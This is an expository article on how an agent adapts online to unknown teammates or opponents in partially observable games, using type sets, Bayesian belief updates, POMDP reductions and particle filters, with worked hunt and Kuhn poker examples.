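# Adapting online to unknown agents in partially observable games, without retraining

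## The problem of playing with unfamiliar agents in a partly hidden game

Type-based reasoning methods let an artificial agent play well with or against other agents it has never met. The agent starts with a list of possible behaviours for the others, called types. During the game, it works out which type it is probably facing and plans its moves accordingly. The methods combine game theory with planning under uncertainty, and they apply to teammates, opponents and players whose interests only partly agree. They are much harder to use when the agent sees only part of the game, because it then cannot see much of the behaviour it must recognise.

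*Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) tests a planner in a small hunting game that shows the difficulty. Two predators chase three prey on a grid. The predators start at random places along the edge, and the prey start together in the centre and tend to move away from any predator they can see. Catching a prey takes both predators, each in a cell next to it. Each predator sees only the five-by-five block of cells around itself, and the hunt ends after 50 steps even if some prey are still free. The designer controls only one predator, the planning agent. Its partner is an "other player" that acquired its hunting habits elsewhere. When the partner is more than two cells away, the planning agent can't see it and must guess both where it is and what it is likely to do. A wrong guess can leave the planning agent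 waiting beside a prey that its partner isn't coming to help catch.

### The game and its parts

The usual model for such a situation is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG: a game with changing states in which each player receives only its own partial observations. Schwartz and colleagues take the model from Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. It has these parts:

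| Part | Meaning | In the hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Players 1 to N | Everyone who chooses actions | The two predators |
| States S, with a starting distribution b₀ | Everything about the situation that matters for what happens next | Where the predators and the free prey are |
| Joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) | One action from each player, all at the same time | One of five actions for each predator |
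| Transition function T(s, a, s′) | The probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′ | Where everyone stands next, including the prey, which move by a fixed program |
| Observation function Zᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) | The probability that player i observes oᵢ when joint action a has led to s′ | What the 25 nearest cells contain |
| Reward function Rᵢ(s, a) | What player i earns at that step | One third of a point to each predator for every capture |

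No player directly sees the state or the other players' actions and observations. A predator learns of its partner's move only if the result appears in the 25 cells it can see. The grid is small, but the game has roughly 7 × 10¹⁰ states and 7 × 10⁶ possible observations for each predator.

The definition of a POSG covers games in which the players' interests are shared, opposed or mixed, and the rewards alone decide whether a game is cooperative. In the hunt, both predators earn the same reward. Schwartz and colleagues also used a pursuit game, in which an evader tries to reach a safe place before a pursuer spots it, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The pursuer knows only a set of places that might be the safe one, and each player receives just six bits of information per step. In a third game, about driving, each player earns a point for reaching its destination and loses a point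 for crashing into another car, so the players' interests only partly overlap.

It also includes several better-known models as special cases. If every player sees the state and everyone's actions, the model becomes a stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. A stochastic game with only one state is a repeated game, such as many rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

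### Histories, policies and types

At step t a player has nothing to go on except its interaction history, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far:

hₜ = o₀ a₀ o₁ a₁ … aₜ₋₁ oₜ

A policy π(a | h) is a rule that gives the probability of each action a after each history h. It depends on the history because the latest observation leaves out so much. For example, a sensible predator keeps chasing a prey that left its 25-cell view two steps ago.

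A type is a complete candidate policy for another player. It gives action probabilities for every history the player could have, including those that never come up. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, point out that the planning agent can treat a type as a black box. A domain expert may have written it by hand, or an algorithm may have learned it from records of past games.

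The type set is the finite collection of types that the planning agent considers possible, and the prior is its belief about them before it has observed any play. In the two-predator hunt, the type set holds five policies from five training runs that differed only in their random seed but produced different ways of hunting. The prior gives each policy a probability of one fifth. When there is more than one other player, each type specifies a policy for each of them. In a four-predator version of the hunt, for example, a type is a team of three predators that all use the same policy.

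Much of the trouble in hidden games arises because a type takes the other player's history as its input, and the planning agent cannot see that history. Suppose that one type always turns towards the nearest prey in view. To predict its next move, the planning agent has to know which prey its partner can see, and so where the partner is. Uncertainty about the type is therefore linked to uncertainty about the state and about the other player's past. Most of the earlier literature avoided this problem by assuming full observation, as do 14 of the 18 entries on type-based reasoning that Albrecht and Stone compare in their survey.

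### What counts as playing well

The planning agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return within a single episode, meaning one run of the game from start to finish:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are its rewards at successive steps. The average is over the types, weighted by the prior, and over the chance events in the game. The discount γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Schwartz and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 50 steps away keeps about 60 percent of its value.

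A best response is a policy that earns the most against one given policy of the other players, so finding one requires knowing whom one is playing. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return under the prior, counting the value of what the agent will learn during play. It can differ greatly from every best response. Suppose two prey stand far apart, one on the left and one on the right, with time to catch only one. The partner is equally likely to be a type that always goes left or a type that always goes right. A capture is worth 1 if the planning agent sets off at once and 0.99 if it sets off a step later. The best response to each type is to set off at once in that type's direction. An agent that does not know the type and sets off at once earns 0.5 on average. If it can first spend one step moving to a spot from which it will see the partner leave, it earns 0.99 with either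 type. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore takes this extra step, which neither best response includes.

A designer could instead give the agent its strategy from an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, give several reasons against this. A game may have more than one equilibrium, and the players may end up in a poor one. An equilibrium also gives no guidance for situations that never arise when everyone follows it. Their main objection is that it requires strong assumptions about the other players, such as perfect rationality, which are hard to justify for a stranger. A best response doesn't need these assumptions, but it is only as good as the agent's prediction of what the stranger will do.

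### A single-agent problem with more to hide

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem for one agent that cannot see the full state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the model from operations research into artificial intelligence planning. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with some probability, and the agent receives a reward and an observation that gives a clue to the new state. The agent bases its plans on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states.

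The agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two types of partner start out equally likely, and one goes left 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. When the agent sees its partner go left, the products are 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to 80 percent for the first type and 20 percent for the second. In a partly hidden game, the agent often does not see its partner's move, so the full update has to account for every move and every past that would fit the agent's own observations.

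A POSG normally has several decision-makers, but a POMDP has only one. If the other players' policies come from a fixed set of types with a fixed prior, however, the planning agent can treat those players as part of its environment. Schwartz and colleagues formalize this by defining a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the state of the game, the other player's type, which never changes, and the other player's history. The type and history together determine the probability of the other player's next action, and the rules of the game determine the probability of everything else. They prove that every policy of the planning agent has the same value in this POMDP as in the original game, so an optimal solution of the POMDP is a Bayes-optimal policy for the game. The proof does not extend to POSGs in general, where the other players' policies need not come from a fixed set. The space of beliefs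 also grows exponentially with the planning horizon and the number of agents.

### What changes during play and what stays the same

"Without retraining" means that the agent's beliefs, memory and plans change during play, while the parameters set by training, such as the weights of a neural network, stay fixed. Much training may still happen beforehand. In the experiments of Schwartz and colleagues, each type is a neural network trained for about ten million steps. Before play, the researchers also ran 1,000 simulated episodes for each combination of policies to measure how well each policy performs in it. During an episode, their planner has between a tenth of a second and 20 seconds for each move. It searches for a good action, takes it, and updates its belief with the observation that follows, without changing any weights. If someone adds a type between episodes, the planner needs simulated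 games with the new type but no new training of its own.

A network's memory can serve a similar purpose. The networks in these experiments have a recurrent layer, whose internal values change with every observation while its weights stay fixed. Such a network can act differently at step 30 than at step 3, even if the two situations look the same, because of what it has observed in between. Offline training against fixed opponents, by contrast, stores what the agent learns in the weights before the game begins.

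Adapting within one episode is also a different task from adapting over many games with the same player. In a repeated game the agent can lose early rounds while it learns and still do well overall, and much of the older theory concerns long-run behavior. Albrecht and Stone describe a well-known 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer, in which players hold beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If their beliefs rule out nothing that can actually happen, their predictions of future play eventually come arbitrarily close to the truth. But this may take longer than a hunt, which lasts at most 50 steps. An agent that identifies its partner at step 45 gains almost nothing unless it meets the same partner again and carries its belief over.

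### Where the ideas came from

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) introduced types to game theory. Harsanyi studied games whose players lack information about one another, such as two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Such a game seems to require endless reasoning: what the first firm thinks about the second firm's costs, what it thinks the second firm thinks about the first firm's costs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this by assuming that chance draws each player from a population of possible types before play begins. Every player knows its own type and the probabilities of the draw, but in general not the other players' types.

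A type in Harsanyi's sense is a set of attributes, such as costs, resources and information, from which the theorist must still work out how the player will behave. Researchers studying artificial agents later used the word for the behaviour itself. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, who combined Harsanyi's games with stochastic games, describe a type as a "programme" that governs what a player does.

The practical problem came from research on teamwork, where methods for coordinating robots had generally assumed that the same people developed all the team's members together. Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, dropped that assumption and studied a single agent that joins an unknown team in simulated or robotic soccer. In 2010 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged the field to build an agent that can "efficiently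 and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". Their example is a group of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or who has learned first aid. Cooperation with unfamiliar teammates and no prior coordination is now called ad hoc teamwork.

Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for comparing ad hoc teammates. The examiner draws a task and a team that can do it, replaces one member, chosen at random, with the candidate, and records the team's score. A rival candidate then takes the same place, and after many draws the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. The test measures one agent's skill, since nobody may change the rest of the team. If a teammate's strategy is fixed, Stone and colleagues write, the agent should simply learn it and play the best response, but the analysis can become intricate once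 the teammate adapts too.

### The standing assumptions

Planning methods of the kind that Schwartz and colleagues use rest on four assumptions:

- The planning agent knows the game model, meaning the transition, observation and reward functions, and can therefore simulate what might happen.
- It knows the type set, and the other player's true policy is in it.
- It knows the prior from which the other player's type comes.
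- The other player keeps the same type for the whole episode.

The last assumption still allows players to adapt. A type is a rule for responding to histories, so a player can learn, or reason about what the planning agent will do, without changing type. The assumption excludes only a switch from one rule to another that no type in the set describes.

Knowing the type set is the more demanding requirement, and it is hard to reconcile with the other agents being unfamiliar. Stone and colleagues let the agent know the pool of possible teammates, but the pool may be infinite and defined only by limits, such as a maximum speed of two metres per second. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy go further and assume the agent knows nothing about the true types. The designer instead supplies a set of guessed types, which may not include the true ones. These guesses can strongly affect performance. When Schwartz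 and colleagues paired their planner with policies from outside its type set in the driving and pursuit games, it scored significantly lower than with policies from the set.

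## Updating beliefs about another player's type

In every version of the problem, the planning agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the other player's type during play. If the agent sees the whole game, it only has to compare what the other player did with what each type would have done. If it sees only part of the game, it must also work out what the other player was responding to.

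### When nothing is hidden

Suppose every player sees the state and everyone's actions. All players then share one history, Hₜ, which lists the states and joint actions so far. Write π(a | H, θ) for the probability that type θ gives to action a after history H. The agent's new belief in θ is its prior P(θ) times the probabilities that θ gave to the other player's actual moves a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁:

Pr(θ | Hₜ) = β · P(θ) · π(a₀ | H₀, θ) · π(a₁ | H₁, θ) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | Hₜ₋₁, θ)

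The constant β makes the beliefs add up to one. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call the updated belief the product posterior, where "posterior" means a belief that takes evidence into account. The game's transition probabilities do not appear in the formula because they cancel. Given the joint action, the next state has the same probability under every type.

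Evidence can build up quickly. If the two candidate types go left 80 and 20 percent of the time, as before, each left move multiplies the odds in favour of the left-leaning type by four, and each right move divides them by four. From equal priors, four left moves and one right move give odds of 64 to 1, or a belief of about 98 percent. A single move can also rule out a type. If the type gave that move zero probability, the belief in it drops to zero and stays there, however well the type fits later moves.

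With several other players, the agent can keep a separate posterior over each player's type and multiply them to get the joint posterior. This assumes the players' types are drawn independently. The players may still react to one another, because each type takes the whole shared history as its input.

The standard algorithm built on this belief is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced. Its name joins Harsanyi's types to Richard Bellman's equation for optimal planning. At each turn HBA works out the expected payoff E of each of its own actions aᵢ and plays the best one, choosing at random if several tie:

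E(aᵢ | H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) · Σ_aⱼ π(aⱼ | H, θ) · Q(aᵢ, aⱼ | H)

Q(a | H) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max E(aᵢ′ | H, a, s′) ]

The first line averages over the types, weighted by the posterior, and over the other player's possible current actions, aⱼ. The second adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of playing optimally from the next state. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original version, the posterior stays at its current value throughout the calculation. Albrecht and colleagues update it along every imagined future, so the value of an action includes the benefit of what it is likely to reveal about the other player's type. The full calculation takes time exponential in the number of players, actions and states, so in practice a programmer must limit its depth or sample from the possible futures.

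HBA also played against visitors at a public science exhibition, in repeated rock-paper-scissors and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. HBA won significantly more often than the visitors at rock-paper-scissors, and its play in the Prisoner's Dilemma led both sides to end up cooperating.

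### When predictions become correct

The main theoretical support for the product posterior comes from Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Albrecht and colleagues extended their result about predictions in repeated games to games with changing states. The extension needs three conditions: the other player's type stays fixed, the true type is in the type set, and every type in the set has a positive prior. Then for any margin ε > 0, however small, there is a time after which every possible continuation of the game satisfies

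(1 − ε) · P_belief ≤ P_true ≤ (1 + ε) · P_belief

P_true is the real probability of that continuation, and P_belief is the probability that HBA gives it. The guarantee covers all future play, not just the next move. To prove it, Albrecht and colleagues treat chance as an extra player whose actions pick the next state. This removes the states from the game, so Kalai and Lehrer's original proof applies.

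An agent can predict another player's actions correctly without knowing that player's type. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which the other player has two possible types, and both cooperate for as long as the planning agent cooperates. If the agent defects, the first type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. An agent that never defects predicts perfectly but learns nothing about the type. If it defects once and the other player switches immediately, its belief in the second type rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The belief then stays at 5/6, because both types defect with certainty after switching.

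*Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer, who assume that each player's beliefs allow for what the others really do. But when two players each optimise against their beliefs about the other, they can easily behave in ways that neither had allowed for. The theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the true type is in the set, and it gives no bound on how long correct predictions will take.

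### A hand of poker with one card hidden

Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, points out that in a fully visible game an agent can count how often the opponent chose each action at each decision point. In poker, a single hidden card often makes this impossible, because an agent that hasn't seen the opponent's card doesn't know which decision point the opponent was at.

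Kuhn poker is a tiny version of poker with three cards: King, Queen and Jack. Two players each put one unit into the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player may bet one more unit or check, which means passing without a bet. After a check, the second player may also check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins the pot. A player facing a bet must either fold, which gives up the pot, or call, which means matching the bet. A call leads to a showdown, where both players show their cards. After a fold, neither player sees the other's card.

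Suppose the planning agent moves first, holds the Queen and checks. The opponent is equally likely to hold the King or the Jack. The type set contains two types with equal priors. The honest type bets only with the King, while the bluffing type always bets with the King and bets half the time with the Jack. The opponent then bets.

| Type and card | Belief before the bet | Probability of betting | Product | Belief after the bet |
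|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, King | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Honest, Jack | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluffing, King | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Bluffing, Jack | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.625, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The bet raised the belief that the opponent is a bluffer from 0.5 to 0.6. A check would have lowered it to one third.

If the agent now folds, it sees no card, and its belief stays at 0.6. If it calls and sees a Jack, only the bluffing type remains, so the belief goes to 1. If it calls and sees a King, the two remaining rows are equal and the belief falls to 0.5. Calling therefore gives the agent information that it cannot get by folding, but it risks losing the bet.

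Ganzfried's general rule is to add up the probabilities of every course of play that fits what the agent saw. After a fold, that means both a bet with the King and a bet with the Jack. But the agent must not add them up too early, because it has to keep the type and the card together in one belief. Suppose that after the bet it kept only two separate probabilities, 0.6 for a bluffer and 0.8 for a King, and treated them as independent. It would then give a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to an honest player with a Jack, which the bet has ruled out. And on seeing a King, it would leave its belief that the player is a bluffer at 0.6, when the right answer is 0.5.

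### The joint belief over state, type and history

The poker agent sees the bet, but in the two-predator hunt the planning agent often has only indirect clues about its partner's actions. Suppose a prey at the edge of its view suddenly runs towards it, perhaps to escape the partner on the other side. This is evidence for types that would have gone there given what the partner had seen.

Schwartz and colleagues therefore define the belief over triples (s, θ, h): a state of the game, a type, and a history of the other player's own actions and observations. Say the planning agent has taken action aᵢ and received observation oᵢ. For every action aⱼ that the other player might have taken, and every observation oⱼ it might have received, the new belief b′ is

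b′(s′, θ, h aⱼ oⱼ) = β · π(aⱼ | h, θ) · Zⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) · Zᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s, θ, h)

where a is the joint action (aᵢ, aⱼ) and h aⱼ oⱼ is the old history with one more action and observation at the end. The sum on the right adds up all the old states from which the game could have reached s′. The factor π is the probability that this type, after this history, would have chosen aⱼ. Zⱼ is the probability that the other player would then have observed oⱼ. Only Zᵢ brings in new evidence, since it measures how well the whole story fits what the planning agent really saw. The type itself is the same before and after.

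The agent gets its belief in a type by summing b′ over all states and histories. If every player sees everything, only one state and one history are possible at each step, and the factors T, Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the same for every type. These factors cancel, so the belief reduces to the product posterior, which is the prior times the probabilities of the observed actions.

The update is hard to compute because h has so many possible values. If the other player has |A| actions and |O| possible observations, each step multiplies the number of its possible histories by up to |A| · |O|. In the pursuit game of Schwartz and colleagues, which has four actions and 64 observations, that factor is 256. After ten steps there are up to 256¹⁰ histories, or about 10²⁴. Each extra player multiplies the total by a similar number. The rules of the game make many of these histories impossible, but far too many remain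 for a computer to list.

The agent can't keep only the other player's latest observation, because a type may respond to the whole history. But if a machine with a few internal states can reproduce a type's behaviour, the agent only needs to track which state the machine is in, and the number of possibilities stops growing with time.

### Turning the game into a single-agent problem

The same triples are the hidden states of the POMDP to which Schwartz and colleagues reduce the game. They build it from the parts of the game as follows:

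| Part of the POMDP | How to build it |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | A triple (s, θ, h) |
| Starting belief | b₀(s) times the prior of θ, with an empty history h |
| Transition to (s′, θ, h aⱼ oⱼ) | π(aⱼ \| h, θ) · T(s, a, s′) · Zⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ); any change of type has probability zero |
| Observation | The planning agent's own observation function Zᵢ |
| Reward | The planning agent's reward Rᵢ, averaged over the actions that θ might choose after h |

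They prove, working backwards from the end of the game, that every policy of the planning agent has the same value in both models. After the last step, the value is zero in both. At any earlier step, the value is the expected reward now plus the expected discounted value of the steps that follow. The two models give the same expected reward and the same probability to each observation the agent might receive, so if their later values agree, their current values agree too. For a game without a fixed end, the calculation can stop at a point beyond which discounting makes further rewards negligible.

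In this POMDP, locating the partner and identifying its type are the same computation, so the agent needs no separate module for recognising types. The table also shows the construction's limits. If the type could change partway through, the third row would be wrong. If the type set didn't include the partner's real policy, no hidden state in the POMDP would describe the real situation, and the agent could only spread its belief over wrong states.

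### When the other player has beliefs too

The triples contain what the other player has done and seen, but not what it believes. A more general model, the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), includes those beliefs. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) define the hidden state of an I-POMDP as the state of the world together with a model of the other player. Some of these models are plain rules that map histories to actions, much like types. Others, which they call intentional, describe a player that acts optimally given its belief and preferences. That belief may be about the planning agent, including the planning agent's beliefs about the other player, and so on without end.

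A game with two doors shows why keeping track of another agent can help. Opening the door with a tiger behind it loses 100 points, and opening the other door wins 10. Listening uses up 1 point and reveals which side the tiger's growl comes from, with 85 percent accuracy. With one step left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90 percent sure where the tiger is. If the agent is alone, two growls from the left make it 97 percent sure. But whenever a second player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. If that happens between the growls, the first growl is worthless and the agent should be only 85 percent sure. An agent that treats the other player as random noise, with a 10 percent chance per turn of opening each door, ends up about 95 percent sure whether or not the tiger moved, and would open a door either way. The agent can do better by using the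 creaks it hears, which indicate what the other player just did with 90 percent accuracy, and by modeling the other player's beliefs to predict when that player is likely to open a door.

To update such a belief, an agent has to simulate how the other player updates its own beliefs. For each observation the other player might have received, the agent computes what that player would now believe and which action it would prefer. If the other player does the same, the calculation never ends, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a fixed depth. A level-0 player treats everyone else as noise, a level-1 player has beliefs about level-0 players, and so on. With at most M models at each level, solving the problem for a level-l agent requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, each potentially very hard to solve.

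*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) explains that this takes so much computation because the belief has too many dimensions and the number of policies grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Nested reasoning makes both problems worse. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed for beliefs by keeping a sample of possibilities at every level of nesting, but their method does not address the number of policies.

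Reasoning about a teammate to a fixed depth can also lead to worse teamwork. *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues, 2014) describes two agents on a small grid who earn 40 points together if one moves right and the other up. Each level-0 agent, reasoning alone, prefers a different move that brings the team 30. A level-1 agent expects this and finds that its best reply is its own level-0 move. The same happens at every higher level, so adding depth never gets the pair to 40. The paper adds level-0 models that learn by trial and error and so can discover the benefit of the cooperative move. In a related grid problem with four steps, this raised the team's score from 21.55 to as much as 53.26, against an optimum of 58.75.

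The type-based approach cannot work out in general how a player with any given belief would act, but it can still model strategic players. In the driving and pursuit games, Schwartz and colleagues trained the lowest type against a player that moves at random, and each of the others as a best response to the type below it. The types therefore embody several levels of reasoning about other players, all of it done in training. During play, the planner only runs each type's network to predict what that type would do after a given history.

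### Particle filters

Even without nested beliefs, an agent can't compute the joint belief exactly in any but small games. The usual solution is a particle filter, which replaces the full distribution with a sample. Each particle is one complete guess at the hidden state and the other player's type and history. If 600 of 1,000 particles contain the bluffing type, the agent's belief in that type is 0.6.

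Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, describe a simple filter for single-agent problems. It needs only a simulator that can play out one step of the game, with no table of probabilities. With triples as particles, the update after each real step goes like this:

1. Pick one of the old particles (s, θ, h) at random.
2. Draw an action for the other player from type θ after history h. Put it into the simulator together with the action the planning agent really took. The simulator returns a new state and an observation for each player.
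3. Compare the simulated observation for the planning agent with the one it really received. If they differ, throw the result away. If they match, add the other player's action and observation to its history and keep the new particle.
4. Repeat until there are enough particles.

The procedure carries out Bayes' rule without multiplying any probabilities. The more likely a guess makes the real observation, the more often it passes the comparison and the more particles it contributes to the new sample. As the number of particles grows, the sample approaches the exact belief.

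In the poker hand, a set of 1,000 particles would start with about 250 for each combination of type and card. When the opponent bets, every attempt that starts from a King succeeds, and so do about half of those that start from a bluffer's Jack. The agent therefore needs about 1,600 attempts to collect 1,000 particles for the new set. Roughly 400 of the new particles are honest players with a King, 400 are bluffers with a King and 200 are bluffers with a Jack, the same proportions as in the exact calculation. If the agent then calls and sees a Jack, only the bluffers with a Jack can produce a match, so the next set contains only bluffers.

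This method is simple, but it wastes simulations. If the real observation has probability p under the current belief, each new particle takes 1/p attempts on average, so an observation with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about a thousand simulations per particle. Many other filters avoid this waste by keeping every particle and weighting it, but they require the probability of the observation, which a plain simulator does not supply. Silver and Veness instead reuse simulations from planning. Their planner already simulates thousands of possible futures to choose its move, and it stores the simulated states it reaches. When the real observation arrives, the stored states that fit it become the new particles.

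Schwartz and colleagues do the same with triples, then add more particles by rejection sampling. They aim for 100 particles per second of planning time, plus one sixteenth more as a reserve. That gives a little over 2,000 particles with 20 seconds per move, but only about ten with a tenth of a second, to cover four or five types and an enormous number of states.

When a filter has few particles, an observation can arrive that none of them can produce, which leaves the filter with nothing to copy. This is called particle deprivation, and it becomes more likely as the game goes on. In a milder form that is harder to notice, the set is still full, but all its particles descend from a few survivors and share the same incorrect history. Types are especially at risk because they never change during an episode. Once the last particle with the true type is gone, copying the others can't bring that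 type back, even if all later evidence favours it. With ten particles and five equally likely types, any given type has about an 11 percent chance of being absent from the first sample.

Silver and Veness counter deprivation by adding new particles, for example by making small random changes to existing ones. This is easy when a particle is only a position on a map, but harder with triples, because their parts must be consistent with each other. If the filter moves a hidden predator one cell to the left, the history in that particle may contain observations that the predator could not have made from its new path.

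### How accurate the beliefs become

Schwartz and colleagues tested their filter by recording two measures at each step of an episode. The first was the probability that the belief assigned to the other player's true policy. The second was the Wasserstein distance between the action probabilities that the belief predicted and those of the true policy. This distance measures how much probability one would have to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The second measure is more relevant to planning, because a planner that confuses two types that act alike can still predict the next move correctly.

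In all of the games tested, belief in the true type rose as the episode went on, and the predicted actions moved closer to the real ones. More planning time also gave more accurate beliefs, with few exceptions. But the number of particles rose in proportion to the time, so an agent with 20 seconds per move had about 200 times as many as one with 0.1 seconds. This makes it hard to tell how much the extra planning itself helped. The tests also met the standing assumptions exactly, since the true policy was always in the type set and the prior matched how the researchers chose that policy.

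In the two-predator hunt, accuracy rose until about step 37, the typical length of an episode, and then fell. Schwartz and colleagues think that long hunts reach unusual situations, which make both the state and the partner's behaviour harder to predict. The later averages also include fewer episodes, since most hunts had already finished, and those that remained may have been the difficult ones.

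They expect larger type sets to cause more trouble for the belief updates than for the search. Each simulation uses one type, so it takes no longer with 15 types than with five, but the same number of particles must cover three times as many types. How many more particles the agent needs depends on how different the types are. If several types would act alike in the situations that come up, a few particles can represent the whole group.

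## What observations cannot reveal, and actions that test the other player

Adding particles brings the planning agent's belief closer to the exact one, but even an exact belief can leave the agent unsure of the other player's type, because it can only use what it observes. The agent may not see the other player's actions, it may see them without the private information behind them, or the situations in which the types differ may never come up. More play often makes up for the first two problems, though slowly. The third can last forever unless the agent changes what it does.

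### Hidden actions, hidden cards and untried situations

Albrecht and Stone note that an agent playing robot soccer or working alongside people usually can't observe others' actions directly and has to infer them from changes in the environment. Some designers write the inference rules by hand, some train a classifier, and some calculate how probable each observation would be after each action.

Inferred actions are weaker evidence than visible ones. Take again the two types that go left 80 and 20 percent of the time, but suppose the agent hears only a noise, which comes from the correct side 75 percent of the time. A noise on the left has probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 under the first type and 0.35 under the second. Hearing it multiplies the odds of the first type by about 1.9, while seeing a move to the left multiplies them by four. The agent needs about four and a half times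 as many moves to become equally sure.

In poker the agent sees every bet, but not the card behind it.

Even when nothing is hidden, a player can't observe how an opponent would act in situations that haven't come up. In Ganzfried's example, a player bets with a King and the opponent folds. That hand alone doesn't show how the opponent would have responded to a check.

### Plays that look the same

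To state exactly what a player can and cannot tell apart, Ganzfried defines an observability function. Let L be the set of all the ways a game can end, each written out as the full course of play that led there. The function

oᵢ : L → P(L)

takes the play that really happened and returns the set of plays that player i still considers possible. P(L) stands for all the subsets of L. Here is the function in Kuhn poker for a planning agent that moves first and holds the Queen, when the opponent holds the King:

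| What happened | What the agent considers possible |
|---|---|
| Agent checks, opponent bets, agent calls | Only this play |
| Agent checks, opponent bets, agent folds | This play, or the same play with a Jack |
| Both check | Only this play |
| Agent bets, opponent calls | Only this play |
| Agent bets, opponent folds | This play, or the same play with a Jack |

Kuhn poker has 30 possible endings, because there are six ways to deal the cards and five ways the betting can go for each deal. Twelve of these endings are folds, in which neither player sees the other's card. Each player has a separate function, which returns a set of two plays after a fold. For example, when the agent folds a Queen, an opponent holding the King can't tell whether the agent had the Queen or the Jack.

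The function depends on customs as well as betting rules. In live poker, the loser of a showdown can sometimes discard their hand without showing it, while online games typically show both hands. Ganzfried uses the online convention. He also notes that several earlier methods assumed players always learn their opponents' private information after each game, which leaves out much of the difficulty.

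Two types are identifiable if the agent can tell them apart using observations it could make. Let P_s(θ) be the probabilities of the agent's observations when it plays policy s against type θ. The agent can distinguish θ from θ′ by playing s only if P_s(θ) and P_s(θ′) differ. For instance, an agent that always bets never gives the opponent a chance to bluff after a check. If the honest and bluffing types respond to bets in the same way, this agent can't tell them apart. If it starts to check, it can, even if it folds to every bet, because the bluffing type bets more often after a check. If two types produce the same observation probabilities under every policy the agent could choose, it can never tell them apart.

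### The price of a hidden card

In Kuhn poker, hidden cards make identification slower but do not prevent it. Suppose the opponent is the bluffing type, and the agent holds the Queen in every hand, checks, and folds to any bet. It sees a bet in 75 percent of hands, where the honest type would bet in 50 percent. Each bet multiplies the odds of a bluffer by 1.5, and each check halves them. The average change per hand in the natural logarithm of the odds is

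0.75 · ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.13

Evidence is measured in nats, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The agent needs 4.6 nats, or about 35 hands at this rate, to go from even odds to 99 percent certainty. Showdowns after two checks add no evidence, because both types check only with the Jack and the agent already knows the card.

If the agent instead calls every bet, it will sometimes see that the opponent bet with a Jack. The honest type never does this, so seeing it once rules that type out. A bluffing opponent holds a Jack in half of the hands and bets with half of those, so the agent sees a bluff in one hand in four and waits four hands on average.

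Calling helps less against an honest opponent, because no single hand can prove that the opponent is honest. The odds that the opponent is a bluffer halve each time it checks with a Jack and don't change when it bets with a King. The agent gains about 0.35 nats of information per hand by calling and 0.14 by folding.

### Correct predictions about an unknown type

In the example from Albrecht and colleagues, the other player is one of two types. Each time the agent defects, one type starts permanent punishment with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. The agent can learn about the other player's type only by defecting, and only until the punishment starts.

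Suppose the agent gives equal priors to the first type, which we call patient, and the second, which we call strict. Each unpunished defection multiplies the odds of the patient type by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the punishment divides them by five. If the other player tolerates three defections and punishes the fourth, the agent assigns the strict type a probability of about 46 percent and keeps that belief for the rest of the game.

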